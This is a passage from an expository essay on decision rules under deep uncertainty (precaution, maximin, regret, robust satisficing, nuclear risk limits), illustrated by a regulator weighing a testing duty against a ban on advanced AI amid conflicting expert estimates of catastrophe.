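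His own answer is to require *consistency*, meaning that a version of the principle can justify a precaution only if the same version does not also recommend against it. For example, he says that if no version could consistently recommend invading Iraq in 2003, precaution could not justify the war. Suppose the regulator starts with a version that covers any scientifically plausible route to catastrophe. If a ban could also plausibly lead to catastrophe, she can't use this version to support it. She could switch to a version that requires stronger evidence, such as experiments, and it would support the ban if only the danger from AI met that standard. If the evidence was equally good on both sides, no version would support a ban. The moderate duty to test and report passes more easily, since it is hard to see how it would cause a catastrophe.

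Steel also supports precaution with history. Regulators' delays have often led to serious and lasting harm, but when he examined supposed cases of excessive precaution, he found that governments had often imposed no regulation at all. Where they did regulate, the measures were mostly limited and easy to reverse, like a warning label on products containing saccharin. This record may make precaution look better than it is, since people can count deaths from asbestos but not the cures that nobody developed. We can also learn little from it about a ban on a major technology, so it supports the regulator's moderate duty better than her ban.

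Another philosopher, Martin Peterson, claimed to prove that every serious version of the principle contradicts reasonable conditions on rational choice. Randall answers that the proof assumes a complete list of outcomes and at least a ranking of their likelihoods, which people who need the principle usually lack. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent*, a later reply to Peterson, conjectures that the principle can be a coherent decision rule.

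### Which precaution to take

Phillips-Robins calls the principle "practically indeterminate" for extreme risks. If the regulator knows only that she should take precautionary measures, she could choose the duty, the ban or even the registration form that has no effect on p. Defenders reply that a principle differs from a rule and that laws and agencies have to fill in the details, as courts do with "reasonable care". But the regulator is one of the people who have to fill them in, so this reply doesn't help her much.

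Steel's second requirement, *efficiency*, helps more. Under it, the regulator should prefer the cheapest precaution that passes the consistency test. On its own, this would lead her to the useless form, so she first has to choose a safety target and treat failure to meet it as the harm. The duty is enough if the target is to halve the risk, but only the ban will do if the target is to eliminate it. The choice between them therefore depends on the target, which Steel's requirements don't determine. A legislature could set a target without settling the dispute over p, because an order to halve the risk means the same whether p is 0.1% or 25%, though an order to keep p below 0.1% would reopen the dispute.

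*Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019) proposes a more exact alternative, in which cautious people give extra weight to bad outcomes without ignoring good ones. Suppose you are choosing between a career in music, with a 10% chance of success that you value at 10, and one in law, with a 99% chance of success that you value at 1. Failure in either is worth nothing. Music has a slightly higher expected value, 1 against 0.99. A cautious person might square the chance of success before multiplying, which gives law a value of 0.98 and music 0.1. Buchak argues that when we choose for people whose attitudes to risk we don't know, we should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be.

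The regulator can apply the same weighting to her options. The chance of avoiding catastrophe, 1 − p, gets a weight of (1 − p)², and the catastrophe gets the rest, about 2p when p is small. The moderate duty is now best when p is between about 0.1% and 10.2%, instead of 0.2% and 19.8%. This makes the sceptic almost indifferent between the duty and doing nothing, but the worried expert still wants a ban. Buchak's method gives a definite answer and counts the cost of precautions, but the regulator needs a value for p to use it.

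*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that aversion to risk is a better basis for the precautionary principle than aversion to unknown probabilities. If so, the regulator would have grounds for precaution even if her experts agreed on the probability of catastrophe.

### How plausible a threat must be

Gardiner limits his precautionary principle to realistic threats, because a principle that covered every imaginable threat would be useless. But if a threat counts as realistic only when its probability is high enough, experts who disagree about that probability may also disagree about whether the principle applies.

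The philosopher David Resnik separates plausibility from probability. His version of the precautionary principle calls for reasonable measures against threats that are both plausible and serious. He considers a threat plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, to be judged by criteria such as coherence, explanatory power, precedent and analogy. A threat can be plausible in this sense even if we think it almost impossible. An expert who denies that a threat is plausible has to say what is wrong with the argument for it, for example that the argument depends on a mechanism that physics rules out.

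The sceptic and the worried expert could both accept that an AI catastrophe is plausible in this sense, since few people would ignore even the sceptic's 0.1% chance of extinction. A law using this test could therefore apply even though their estimates of p differ 250-fold. But a loose test also covers more of the threats that a ban might create, which brings back the problem of conflicting precautions. A stricter test would exclude some of those threats, but the experts would be more likely to disagree about which risks met it. Courts face a similar choice when they decide whether a risk is merely hypothetical.

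Toxicologists can be cautious without estimating a probability. They take a dose that seems acceptable in animal experiments and divide it, usually by 100, to set an acceptable dose for people. The divisor is a convention that provides a margin of safety, and regulators can replace it when they have better information. This method requires a measured starting point, and nobody has an equivalent measurement for advanced AI.

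### Two arguments for regulating AI

Tokson applies maximin to AI, arguing that when a technology has uncertain costs and benefits and creates a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe, governments should choose the policy with the best worst case. For AI, he argues, this means regulating now. As a small first step, he supported California's SB 1047, a bill to impose basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models. The governor vetoed it two weeks later. In an earlier article, Arbel, Tokson and Lin had argued that a precautionary approach should cover AI as a technology, not just its individual uses.

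Tokson doesn't need an exact probability, only agreement that the risk is more than trivial, and he uses surveys of AI experts to show that it is. One can consistently doubt that 10% is an accurate estimate and still accept it as evidence that the true figure isn't one in a billion. But Tokson never says how probable a risk must be to count as more than trivial, so the sceptic's 0.1% may or may not qualify.

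More seriously, maximin doesn't support the law Tokson wants. Basic safety requirements make a catastrophe less likely but no less severe, so someone who looked only at the worst case would see no benefit in the regulator's moderate duty and would choose the ban. Tokson also concedes that regulation might be unjustified if the benefits of AI outweighed its harms, but that comparison is irrelevant under strict maximin. His conclusion is easier to defend by comparing expected losses, since the regulator's duty is worthwhile at any probability above 0.2%.

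Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a legal obligation to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction, even though scientists disagree about how large that risk is. They derive this obligation from the precautionary principle and human rights law together. In their view, the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law that now covers any existential risk, not only environmental ones, and human rights law requires states to take positive steps to protect the right to life.

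This argument assumes even less about probability than Tokson's. Druzin and colleagues say there is general agreement that the risk is above zero, and they base the rest of their argument on the size of the possible harm. But almost any powerful technology carries a risk above zero. If p were one in a billion, the regulator's duty would cost 1 unit and reduce the expected loss by half a millionth of a unit. The argument would be stronger with a plausibility test like Resnik's. The philosopher Simon Caney defends a rights-based principle with such a test for climate change, under which governments must choose an alternative to any policy that could plausibly lead to serious rights violations if the alternative would not, however unlikely the violations are. If this principle were applied to AI, a patient could reply that a ban also threatens her right to life.

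States could also reject the premise that precaution is legally binding, whatever probability they assign to catastrophe. EU courts have treated precaution as a general principle of law, but the United States has opposed the word "principle" in international negotiations because it can imply a binding source of law. The Rio Declaration refers to a precautionary "approach". Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact scope. Even if a court accepted their whole argument, a government that required only testing and reporting could plausibly claim to have met its obligation.

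## Worst-case, regret and satisficing rules

A regulator who has decided to take some precaution still has to choose which one, and she may have no single probability to use. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for this situation. Under each rule, she compares her options across every probability that she thinks a credible expert could hold, here anything from 0.1% to 25%. The rules lead to different choices, so she needs a reason to prefer one.

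In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) describe the uncontroversial first step of discarding any *dominated* option. One option dominates another if it is never worse and sometimes better. For example, doing nothing dominates the useless registration form. But none of the regulator's three main options dominates another, because each is best at some probability between 0.1% and 25%. Dominitz and Manski think there are reasonable ways to proceed after this step, but no single best one.

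### The worst expected loss

The best-known rule comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989). A person has a set C of probability distributions and a function u that measures how good each outcome is for her. She values an act f at its lowest expected utility across the set,

J(f) = min { E_P[u(f)] : P in C },

and chooses the act with the highest J. The regulator counts losses, so she finds the largest expected loss of each option and picks the option for which it is smallest. The largest losses all occur at 25%. They are 250 for no duty, 126 for the moderate duty and 100 for the ban, so she orders the ban.

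The case for this rule starts from an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg proposed in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on in either urn, but they would rather bet on the first urn. No single probability explains this, because if they thought red less than 50% likely in the second urn, they should be keen to bet on black there. A range of probabilities explains it, because if the chance of red in the second urn could be anything from 30% to 70%, a $100 bet on either colour has a worst expected value of $30, compared with $50 in the first urn.

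Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose choices meet certain conditions behaves as if she used their formula. Most of the conditions are standard, but two need explaining. *Uncertainty aversion* means that she never objects to hedging between acts she likes equally. With the second urn, she could toss a coin to decide which colour to bet on, which gives her a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains. *Certainty-independence* means that if she prefers act f to act g, she still prefers f after both are mixed in the same proportion with the same guaranteed outcome. The classical theory requires this for mixtures with any act, which rules out a preference for hedging.

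This rule is milder than the strict maximin that Tokson applies to AI, because it counts halving the risk as an improvement and so ranks the duty ahead of doing nothing. But the regulator still acts exactly as if the worried expert were right, and her choice would stay the same even if a thousand more experts agreed with the sceptic.

### Sunstein's objections to maximin

Sunstein thinks maximin runs into serious problems when eliminating the worst case imposes high costs and risks, removes large benefits or "miracles", or creates new risks that are themselves uncertain.

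He illustrates the first problem with a society that faces many hazards. Some might be catastrophic, but nobody can say how likely they are. Others are very bad but not catastrophic, with probabilities from 1% to 90%. Removing any one hazard is expensive. Under maximin, the society spends its money on the possible catastrophes, and removing even one may leave it with nothing to spend on a harm that is 90% likely.

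A hypothetical technology illustrates the second problem. Compared with a ban, it could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million a year at worst. Maximin requires the ban. Sunstein thinks that a regulator who can easily bear that loss might reasonably follow maximax instead, choosing the option with the best possible outcome.

The third problem, which could change the regulator's decision, is that she has assumed a ban removes all the risk. If developers might move abroad and leave as much as a 2.6% chance of catastrophe, the ban's worst expected loss rises to 126 units, the same as the duty's. If the chance could be any higher, maximin favours the duty. So a regulator who uses maximin has to examine the worst case under the ban as carefully as the worst case without it.

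Economists often also object that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion. Sunstein rejects this objection for pure uncertainty, because a person who has no probabilities cannot be ignoring them. He accepts that it has some force when the probability is known to lie within a low range, such as 0.02% to 0.05%. Gilboa and Schmeidler's version, which compares worst expected losses, largely avoids this problem. If 0.05% were the highest credible estimate, these losses would be 0.5 units for no duty, 1.25 for the duty and 100 for the ban, so the regulator would do nothing.

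Like Gardiner, Sunstein would still use maximin when avoiding a much worse outcome means giving up little. He thinks a regulator can often judge without any probabilities whether a case meets this condition.

### Giving the best case some weight

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between looking only at the worst case and looking only at the best. The regulator chooses a number α between 0 and 1 and scores each option by

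α × (largest expected loss) + (1 − α) × (smallest expected loss).

The rule is maximin when α, the weight on the worst case, is 1, and the decision-maker considers only the best case when α is 0. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) adopts a rule of this kind because the rule works directly from the set of probabilities, without requiring anyone to say how likely each one is to be correct.

With α at one half, the scores are 125.5 for no duty, 63.75 for the duty and 100 for the ban. The duty has the lowest score for any α between about 0.4% and 79%. The first two scores equal the expected losses the regulator got by averaging her experts' probabilities. In her example, each expected loss either rises in a straight line with p or stays flat, so weighting the two ends of the range is the same as linear pooling with a weight of α on the worried expert. Choosing α therefore has the same effect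 as choosing how much to trust that expert, even if she thinks of it as a measure of her caution.

The Hurwicz rule depends only on a policy's best and worst cases, so it can miss important differences between policies when losses are nonlinear. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) compares two tax policies that do about equally well when markets work as textbooks describe and about equally badly when markets fail severely, but one does much better in between. The Hurwicz rule ignores that advantage, and may even favour the other policy if it is slightly better at the extremes.

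*Smooth ambiguity aversion*, which Klibanoff and colleagues proposed in 2005, takes the middle of the range into account. The regulator gives each probability pᵢ a weight μᵢ, according to how likely she thinks it is to be the right one. Written for losses, where L(a, p) is the expected loss of option a at probability p, the score is

V(a) = μ₁φ(L(a, p₁)) + … + μₙφ(L(a, pₙ)).

The function φ curves upwards, so large expected losses count disproportionately. The weights represent the decision-maker's beliefs about the experts, and the curvature of φ represents how much she dislikes being unsure which of them is right. The Hurwicz rule combines the two in α.

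Suppose she gives her two experts equal weight and squares the losses. After she takes the square root of each total to return to the original units, no duty scores about 177, the duty 89 and the ban 100, so she chooses the duty. If she instead cubes the losses and takes the cube root, the duty scores 100.01, slightly worse than the ban, so she orders the ban. She would probably struggle to justify squares over cubes to a court. She also needs the weights, and if she had good grounds for those, she could have used them to pool the experts' probabilities.

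### Minimax regret

The statistician Leonard Savage thought it too pessimistic to consider only worst cases. In a 1951 review he suggested measuring *regret*, the gap between what an option gives you and what the best available option would have given you. Under minimax regret, the regulator chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest:

min over a of max over p of [L(a, p) − min over d of L(d, p)],

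where d runs through all the options she could have chosen. The largest regrets are 150 for no duty and 26 for the duty, both at 25%, and 99 for the ban, at 0.1%. She chooses the duty.

Dominitz and Manski find the rule appealing because it limits how far a choice can fall short of the best one, whatever the truth turns out to be. It also counts how much a ban would waste if the sceptic were right, which maximin ignores, and it rejects the ban because of that waste.

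She has to calculate regret from expected losses to get this result. If she used final outcomes instead, the duty's largest regret would be 901 units, because she might pay for the duty and still suffer a catastrophe that a ban would have prevented. The ban's largest regret would be 100, the cost of banning something harmless. Minimax regret would then favour the ban, so the rule supports the duty only if she uses probabilities.

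Climate economists have used both rules. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) finds that choosing by the worst case is often too conservative, and describes several studies that minimise the largest regret instead. But minimising regret doesn't always favour the milder policy. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) built 100 models of the climate and the economy from published work and compared how much each policy would fall short if another model were correct. Protecting against errors in the models favoured faster cuts in emissions.

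### Good enough over the widest range

*Robust satisficing* drops the search for the best option at any one probability. The regulator sets a limit T on the expected loss she will accept and chooses the option that stays within it over the largest part of the range. In symbols, she makes

R(a) = μ{ p in C : L(a, p) ≤ T }

as large as possible, where μ now measures the size of a set of probabilities. People adopt this rule because the best policy under one estimate can be disastrous if the estimate is wrong, and they would rather have something acceptable in most cases. It resembles a finding that Sunstein cites from experiments on distributing income. Most participants wanted the highest average income, provided that nobody fell below a minimum.

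If the limit is 50 units, the duty stays within it up to a probability of 9.8%, and doing nothing does so up to 5%. The ban always exceeds it because it costs 100, so the regulator chooses the duty. If the limit is 110, the duty stays within it up to 21.8%, doing nothing up to 11%, and the ban at every probability, so she orders a ban. Allowing larger losses leads her to the stricter measure because the ban's certain cost is below 110, while the duty's expected loss at 25% is above it.

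| Rule | No duty | Moderate duty | Ban | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin expected utility (worst expected loss) | 250 | 126 | 100 | Ban |
| Hurwicz, α = 50% | 125.5 | 63.75 | 100 | Duty |
| Smooth ambiguity, squared losses, equal weights | 177 | 89 | 100 | Duty |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 150 | 26 | 99 | Duty |
| Satisficing, limit of 50 | Passes up to 5% | Passes up to 9.8% | Never passes | Duty |
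| Satisficing, limit of 110 | Passes up to 11% | Passes up to 21.8% | Always passes | Ban |

### Which experts to admit

The duty does best in four of the six rows, but that result depends on the range of estimates the regulator admits. If she uses minimax regret and the highest estimate she admits is h, the duty's largest regret is 1 + 500h − 100 and the ban's is 99. These are equal when h is 39.6%. Admitting a single forecaster with a higher estimate, such as Geoffrey Hinton, whose reported estimate is about 50%, would switch her from the duty to the ban. Under maximin, the switch comes at 19.8%, so excluding the most worried forecasters as not credible could move her from the ban to the duty.

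Satisficing with a limit of 50 is more stable, because no option meets that limit at probabilities above 9.8%, so adding a forecaster with a higher estimate would not change the result. With a limit of 110, the ban beats the duty only because the range of estimates extends past 21.8%. If the highest estimate were 20%, the two would tie.

Under any of these rules, a developer who wants to avoid a ban has more reason to argue about who counts as an expert than to produce evidence about the technology. Pooling is less vulnerable to this tactic, at least if the regulator averages the forecasts, because one more forecaster among a hundred hardly changes the average.

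Dominitz and Manski acknowledge that the best action can change markedly with the set of possibilities a person starts from, even if her values and decision rule stay the same. They say she can make the set too small, out of unjustified confidence, or so large that she ignores credible information. If the regulator made the first mistake and considered only estimates from 1% to 15%, the duty would dominate both other options. Dominitz and Manski want the set to be "realistic", but admit that this word is vague too.

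Brian Hill and Richard Bradley have each developed rules that respond to this problem by relating the set of probabilities to the importance of the decision. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, mentions Hill's work among the approaches that add structure to a set of probabilities. The decision-maker has several ranges, one inside another. She is not very confident that the truth lies in the narrowest range and is much more confident that it lies in the widest. The more that is at stake, the more confidence she requires. She then applies a rule such as Gilboa and Schmeidler's to the range that gives her that much confidence:

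choose a to minimise max { L(a, p) : p in C(s) },

where C(s) is the range she uses when the stakes are s.

Suppose the regulator has some confidence in a range of 1% to 5%, more in 0.5% to 15%, and a great deal in 0.1% to 25%. The worst expected losses are 50, 26 and 100 for the first range and 150, 76 and 100 for the second, so she chooses the duty in both cases. She orders a ban only with the third range. The approach gives her a principled reason to leave extreme estimates out of minor decisions without dismissing the people who made them. But a decision about catastrophe has about the highest stakes possible, so she would use the widest range and order the ban. The approach would help more with smaller decisions, such as whether to fund a year of tests.

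She would also need to ask the experts how confident they are, much as Lohn suggests. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change already reports something like this, Mogensen and Thorstad note, using five levels of confidence alongside a separate scale of likelihood.

### Robust Decision Making

Real policies have too many uncertain inputs to work through by hand. Around 2000, RAND researchers developed a computer-based method called Robust Decision Making. RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* describes the method's aim as improving decisions rather than predictions. Mogensen and Thorstad explain the steps using a study by David Robalino and Robert Lempert (2000), who asked whether governments should subsidise energy-efficient technology as well as tax carbon.

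1. They built a model in which many different agents decide how to use energy. These decisions affect the economy and government policy, which in turn affect what the agents do later.
2. They chose three policies to compare: a carbon tax, a technology subsidy, and both together.
3. They used data and theory to limit each input to plausible values. Some inputs had a single value, such as 280 parts per million for carbon dioxide before industrialisation. Others had a range, such as how strongly energy costs affect economic growth.
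4. There were far too many combinations to test, so a search algorithm picked 1,611 of them to represent the rest. The researchers then identified the five inputs that mattered most to the decision, varied those, and held the others at their average values.
5. They calculated each policy's regret in each of the resulting scenarios and looked for the conditions under which it did well or badly.
6. The last step is to search the full set of combinations for counterexamples. If analysts find any, they can change the policies and repeat the analysis.

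Robalino and Lempert found that the tax and subsidy together could do better than the tax alone only if people differed in their preferences and either the technology became much more productive at scale or people could learn about it by using it. When the researchers gave every scenario equal weight, the combined policy was preferable if serious climate damage and departures from textbook economics were both at least moderately likely.

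The study identifies which facts officials should debate, though not which policy a government should adopt. Those facts are easier to investigate than the overall probability of climate disaster.

Helgeson gives the simple example of Boston's water supply. Planners set a target of meeting demand in full in 95% of years, then worked out which combinations of temperature and rainfall would make the existing reservoirs miss it. This divides all possible climates into "Too Dry" and "Wet Enough", and the planners can ask scientists for the probability of just these two. But "Too Dry" covers both a slight shortfall and a severe one. This matters a great deal for catastrophic risks, because if an accident and an extinction both count simply as missing the target, the analysis leaves out most of what people are worried about.

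The Port of Los Angeles faced a decision more like the regulator's. Sriver, Lempert and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions*, worked with its staff on whether to protect container terminals against extreme flooding at their next upgrade. The edge of the terminals is about 3.7 metres above mean sea level, and high-voltage cables run underneath at 2.8 metres. Because scientists disagree about how fast the ice sheets could melt, the researchers started with the future conditions in which protection would be worth its cost, rather than with a single forecast. They then calculated how probable those conditions had to be to justify the investment, and compared this break-even probability with the available evidence about sea levels, including evidence in which they had little confidence.

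Sriver and colleagues also did a conventional analysis that combined the best evidence into a single set of probabilities, and it led to similar investment recommendations. That is reassuring for anyone who worries that robust methods produce eccentric answers, but it also suggests that the main advantage of these methods may be helping people reach a decision together.

### Whether robust satisficing is a good rule

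Lempert and his colleagues generally recommend robust satisficing when uncertainty is deep. The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether robust satisficing is a rational way to choose. They don't think this can be judged from its track record, because the method is young and the policies it informs take decades to play out. The case for the method therefore has to rest on its intuitive appeal.

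They attribute that appeal to an objection to relying on a best guess. The same objection applies to maximin and the Hurwicz rule, which let one or two extreme probabilities determine the decision, however many others support a different choice.

But there are infinitely many probabilities between 0.1% and 25%, so the regulator needs a way to measure parts of the range before she can say that one option passes at more of them than another. Suppose the duty is unavailable and she will accept a regret of up to 20 units. Doing nothing then passes at probabilities up to 12%, and a ban passes at 8% and above. If she measures in percentage points, the ban passes over 17 points and doing nothing over 11.9, so she orders the ban. If she uses the same expert estimates but counts every doubling of the probability equally, doing nothing passes over about four times as much of the range as the ban, so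 she does nothing.

A measure of this kind looks very much like a probability. If the regulator treats every value from 0.1% to 25% as equally likely to be correct, she is committed to an overall probability of 12.55%. This favours a ban, which beats doing nothing above 10%. If she treats every doubling as equally likely, her overall probability is about 4.5%, and doing nothing is better. She could have reached either answer by minimising expected loss. Mogensen and Thorstad take this objection from Savage, and it is awkward for people who turned to robust satisficing because they thought the evidence supported no single probability.

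They offer the possible reply that the probabilities in the set might together represent an opinion that is properly vague, instead of being rival candidates for the truth. Measuring the set would then not mean saying how likely each member is to be correct. They aren't sure this will persuade people, partly because supporters of Robust Decision Making often describe the probabilities as "unknown", which implies that one of them is correct. The reply also fails when analysts count possible futures instead of probabilities, as Robalino and Lempert did, since exactly one future will happen.

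Mogensen and Thorstad then compare each probability to a voter to explain why a rule should count the cases where an option is good enough instead of those where it is best. Under Martin Starr's older domain criterion, each voter backs only her favourite option. In the regulator's example, the duty is best over 19.6 percentage points of the range and the ban over 5.2, so the duty wins. But if officials drafted five slightly different versions of the duty that split those 19.6 points equally, each would get about 3.9 and the ban would win. Satisficing is like approval voting, where voters can back every option they find acceptable, so similar options don't take votes from each other.

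This works only if the standard for "acceptable" stays fixed when the list of options changes. Practitioners of Robust Decision Making usually define it by regret, which depends on what else is available. Minimax regret has the same problem. Suppose the highest estimate is 45%. The ban then has the smallest maximum regret, at 99 units, compared with 126 for the duty. Someone then proposes subsidising the technology, which would bring 60 units of benefits and double the risk. If the sceptic is right, the subsidy is the best option, with an expected gain of 58 units, and the ban's regret rises to 158. The duty's maximum regret is still 126, so the regulator switches from the ban to the duty because of a subsidy she would never choose.

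Lempert and his colleagues defend regret by arguing that decision-makers don't want to look foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad give more weight to consistency and prefer a fixed limit, especially for catastrophes. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it. Mogensen and Thorstad don't reach a final verdict on robust satisficing, because other voting methods might be better still. A fixed limit also places more responsibility on whoever sets it, since the choice between 50 and 110 units determines whether the regulator requires testing or imposes a ban.

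### Applications to AI policy

These methods have had little use in AI policy so far. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a 2026 forum post, proposes building software to test AI policies against thousands of simulated futures. Its author had not seen anyone do this.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) carried out a smaller exercise without simulations in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They asked what capabilities governments would need whichever AI crisis came. They collected 28 scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. Within each class, they chose scenarios to maximize variety rather than likelihood. They then judged whether a given capability would apply in each scenario, how well it would work, what harm it might do and whether anything could replace it.

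They used these ratings to rank the capabilities under five decision rules. One rule counted the scenarios in which a capability would help without serious side effects, another counted those in which nothing could replace it, and a third considered only the most severe scenarios. Most of the rules gave nearly the same ranking, with the ability to mobilise government institutions and to act jointly with other countries near the top. The exception was a rule that counted only the scenarios in which a capability could stop the crisis outright. Mobilising institutions met that test in 4% of scenarios, while containing an AI system already in use met it in 32%, the highest share.

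If the result held up, a government could start building the top-ranked capabilities before settling either the probabilities or its attitude to risk. But the evidence is thin. Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, assigned the scores themselves, and say they consider the specific ranking tentative. The study also concerns what governments should be ready to do, so it doesn't help the regulator choose between a duty and a ban.

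It also requires deciding which possibilities to include. Mengesha and colleagues gave their scenarios no weights, to avoid making predictions, but recognise that the mix of scenarios then acts as a weighting. They cite the 15 national planning scenarios used by the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, 12 of which involved terrorism. The resulting list of capabilities emphasised terrorism at the expense of other threats.

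## Numerical risk limits and plausibility tests

A legislature or agency can also decide in advance how much risk it will accept. Nuclear regulators have done so by setting a maximum probability for an accident. Courts and environmental agencies have more often asked whether a harm is credible enough to deserve attention, without asking how likely it is.

### The American nuclear safety goals

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires "adequate protection" of the public but doesn't specify how much protection is adequate. For two decades, American officials assumed that certain severe accidents would happen, without using probabilities, and required reactors to have enough barriers and backup systems to cope with them.

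The Reactor Safety Study of October 1975, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, was the first full attempt to calculate the odds of a reactor accident. Its analysts listed the ways an accident could start and multiplied the frequency of each by the chance that each safety system would then fail. For example, if a hypothetical plant lost outside power once in 20 years, its generators failed to start one time in 100, and the crew failed to restore power in time in one of 20 such cases, the core would overheat about once in 40,000 years. This method underestimates the frequency of accidents if one event, such as a flood, can disable several systems at once.

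The study put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year, and its summary compared the danger to the public with that from meteorites. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its margins of error, and could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979 and stopped treating the overall risk estimate as reliable. Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island. The study had identified small leaks and operators' mistakes as important sources of risk, and both contributed to the accident. So the method was useful for finding weak points, even though nobody could vouch for the overall risk estimate.

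The accident also led the NRC to say how safe a reactor should be. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, an official NRC history from 2025, describes the result. Under the 1986 policy, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death that people living within a mile already face. A plant should also add no more than 0.1% to the cancer deaths expected among people within ten miles. The policy proposed that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. In 1990 the Commission called a core damage probability below one in 10,000 per year "a very useful subsidiary benchmark".

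None of these figures is a legal limit. The Commission said in 1990 that risk estimates were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. Its advisory committee wanted officials to use the goals to judge whether the regulations were strict enough, not to pass or fail individual plants. Travers (2001), in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, recalls that the policy "was not a regulation" but shaped the guidelines for deciding when existing plants needed improvements.

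Plant operators generally produce the estimates, and the NRC reviews them. Operating experience provides only a weak check. A hundred reactors that exactly met the core damage benchmark would have one such accident per century on average. Forty years without one would hardly show that they met it, because reactors with three times the risk would still have a 30% chance of the same record. Nobody can test the one-in-a-million figure this way.

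The goals are also poorly suited to catastrophes. They limit the risk to a typical person near the plant, so they are the same whether ten people or ten million live there. The advisory committee's first proposal, in 1980, would have given extra weight to rare accidents that killed many people at once, but the 1986 policy did not include this.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British regulators combine limits on risk with a duty to keep reducing it. For nuclear plants, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is "broadly acceptable" (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). In between, the operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means taking every further precaution unless its cost would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. The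 test goes back to a 1949 coal-mine case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, and Parliament made it a general duty of employers in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. A nuclear operator sets out its reasoning in a safety case, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation assesses. In a prosecution, the employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

Applied to AI, these limits would require action on either expert's estimate. The sceptic's 0.1% by 2100 is about one in 75,000 per year, and the worried expert's 25% is about one in 260. If the catastrophe killed everyone, these would also be each person's risk of death. The worried expert's figure is far above the unacceptable level, and the sceptic's falls in the range where ALARP applies. (The British limits apply to one plant, though, while the estimates cover the whole AI industry.)

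ALARP also changes the regulator's break-even points. If "grossly disproportionate" means more than ten times the benefit, the moderate duty is required at any probability above 0.02%, down from 0.2%. The sceptic would then have to support it, because by her estimate it costs only twice as much as it saves. The probability above which a ban is worth its extra cost also falls tenfold, from 19.8% to about 2%. ALARP therefore favours safety, but the range of probabilities over which the moderate duty is best is proportionally no wider than before. Critics call the principle vague and say that it can stifle innovation.

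### When the calculation may be wrong

A numerical limit is only as good as the estimate that someone compares with it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report really gives the probability of disaster *if its argument is sound*. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

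Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the argument has a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it does. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶,

or about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of this risk comes from the chance that the report is wrong, so making its calculation more precise would barely help.

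The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also discuss a safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York, which put the risk of creating a dangerous strangelet below two in a billion per year of operation. The argument had about 30 steps, so even one chance in 10,000 of an error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that it was flawed.

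The argument had a gap that the experts missed. It relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays cause similar collisions and have not destroyed the Earth. But people would observe that their own planet had survived even in a universe where most planets don't. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still below one in a trillion per year.

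A second safety team for the same collider had trouble with both its arithmetic and its judgement. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an article on collider litigation, the team calculated that the chance of catastrophe was below one in 5,000 under one set of assumptions, and called this "a comfortable margin of error". After an outside critic found problems, the team changed the bound to one in 50,000 and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. Declining was sensible, because physicists have no special authority to decide what chance of losing the Earth other people should accept.

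Ord and colleagues work backwards from a risk limit for the larger collider at CERN. A 1.5 in 10 million chance of losing 6.5 billion lives amounts to about 1,000 expected deaths. If society would accept that many, and there is one chance in 10,000 that the safety argument is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They doubt that anyone had justified so low a figure, but they admit that people have very little idea what it should be. This is the weakest part of their case, because a flaw in a safety argument is not in itself a reason to expect a disaster. Their method also depends on a judgement of plausibility. They answer the objection that even dropping a pencil might destroy the world by saying that there is no plausible mechanism, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal.

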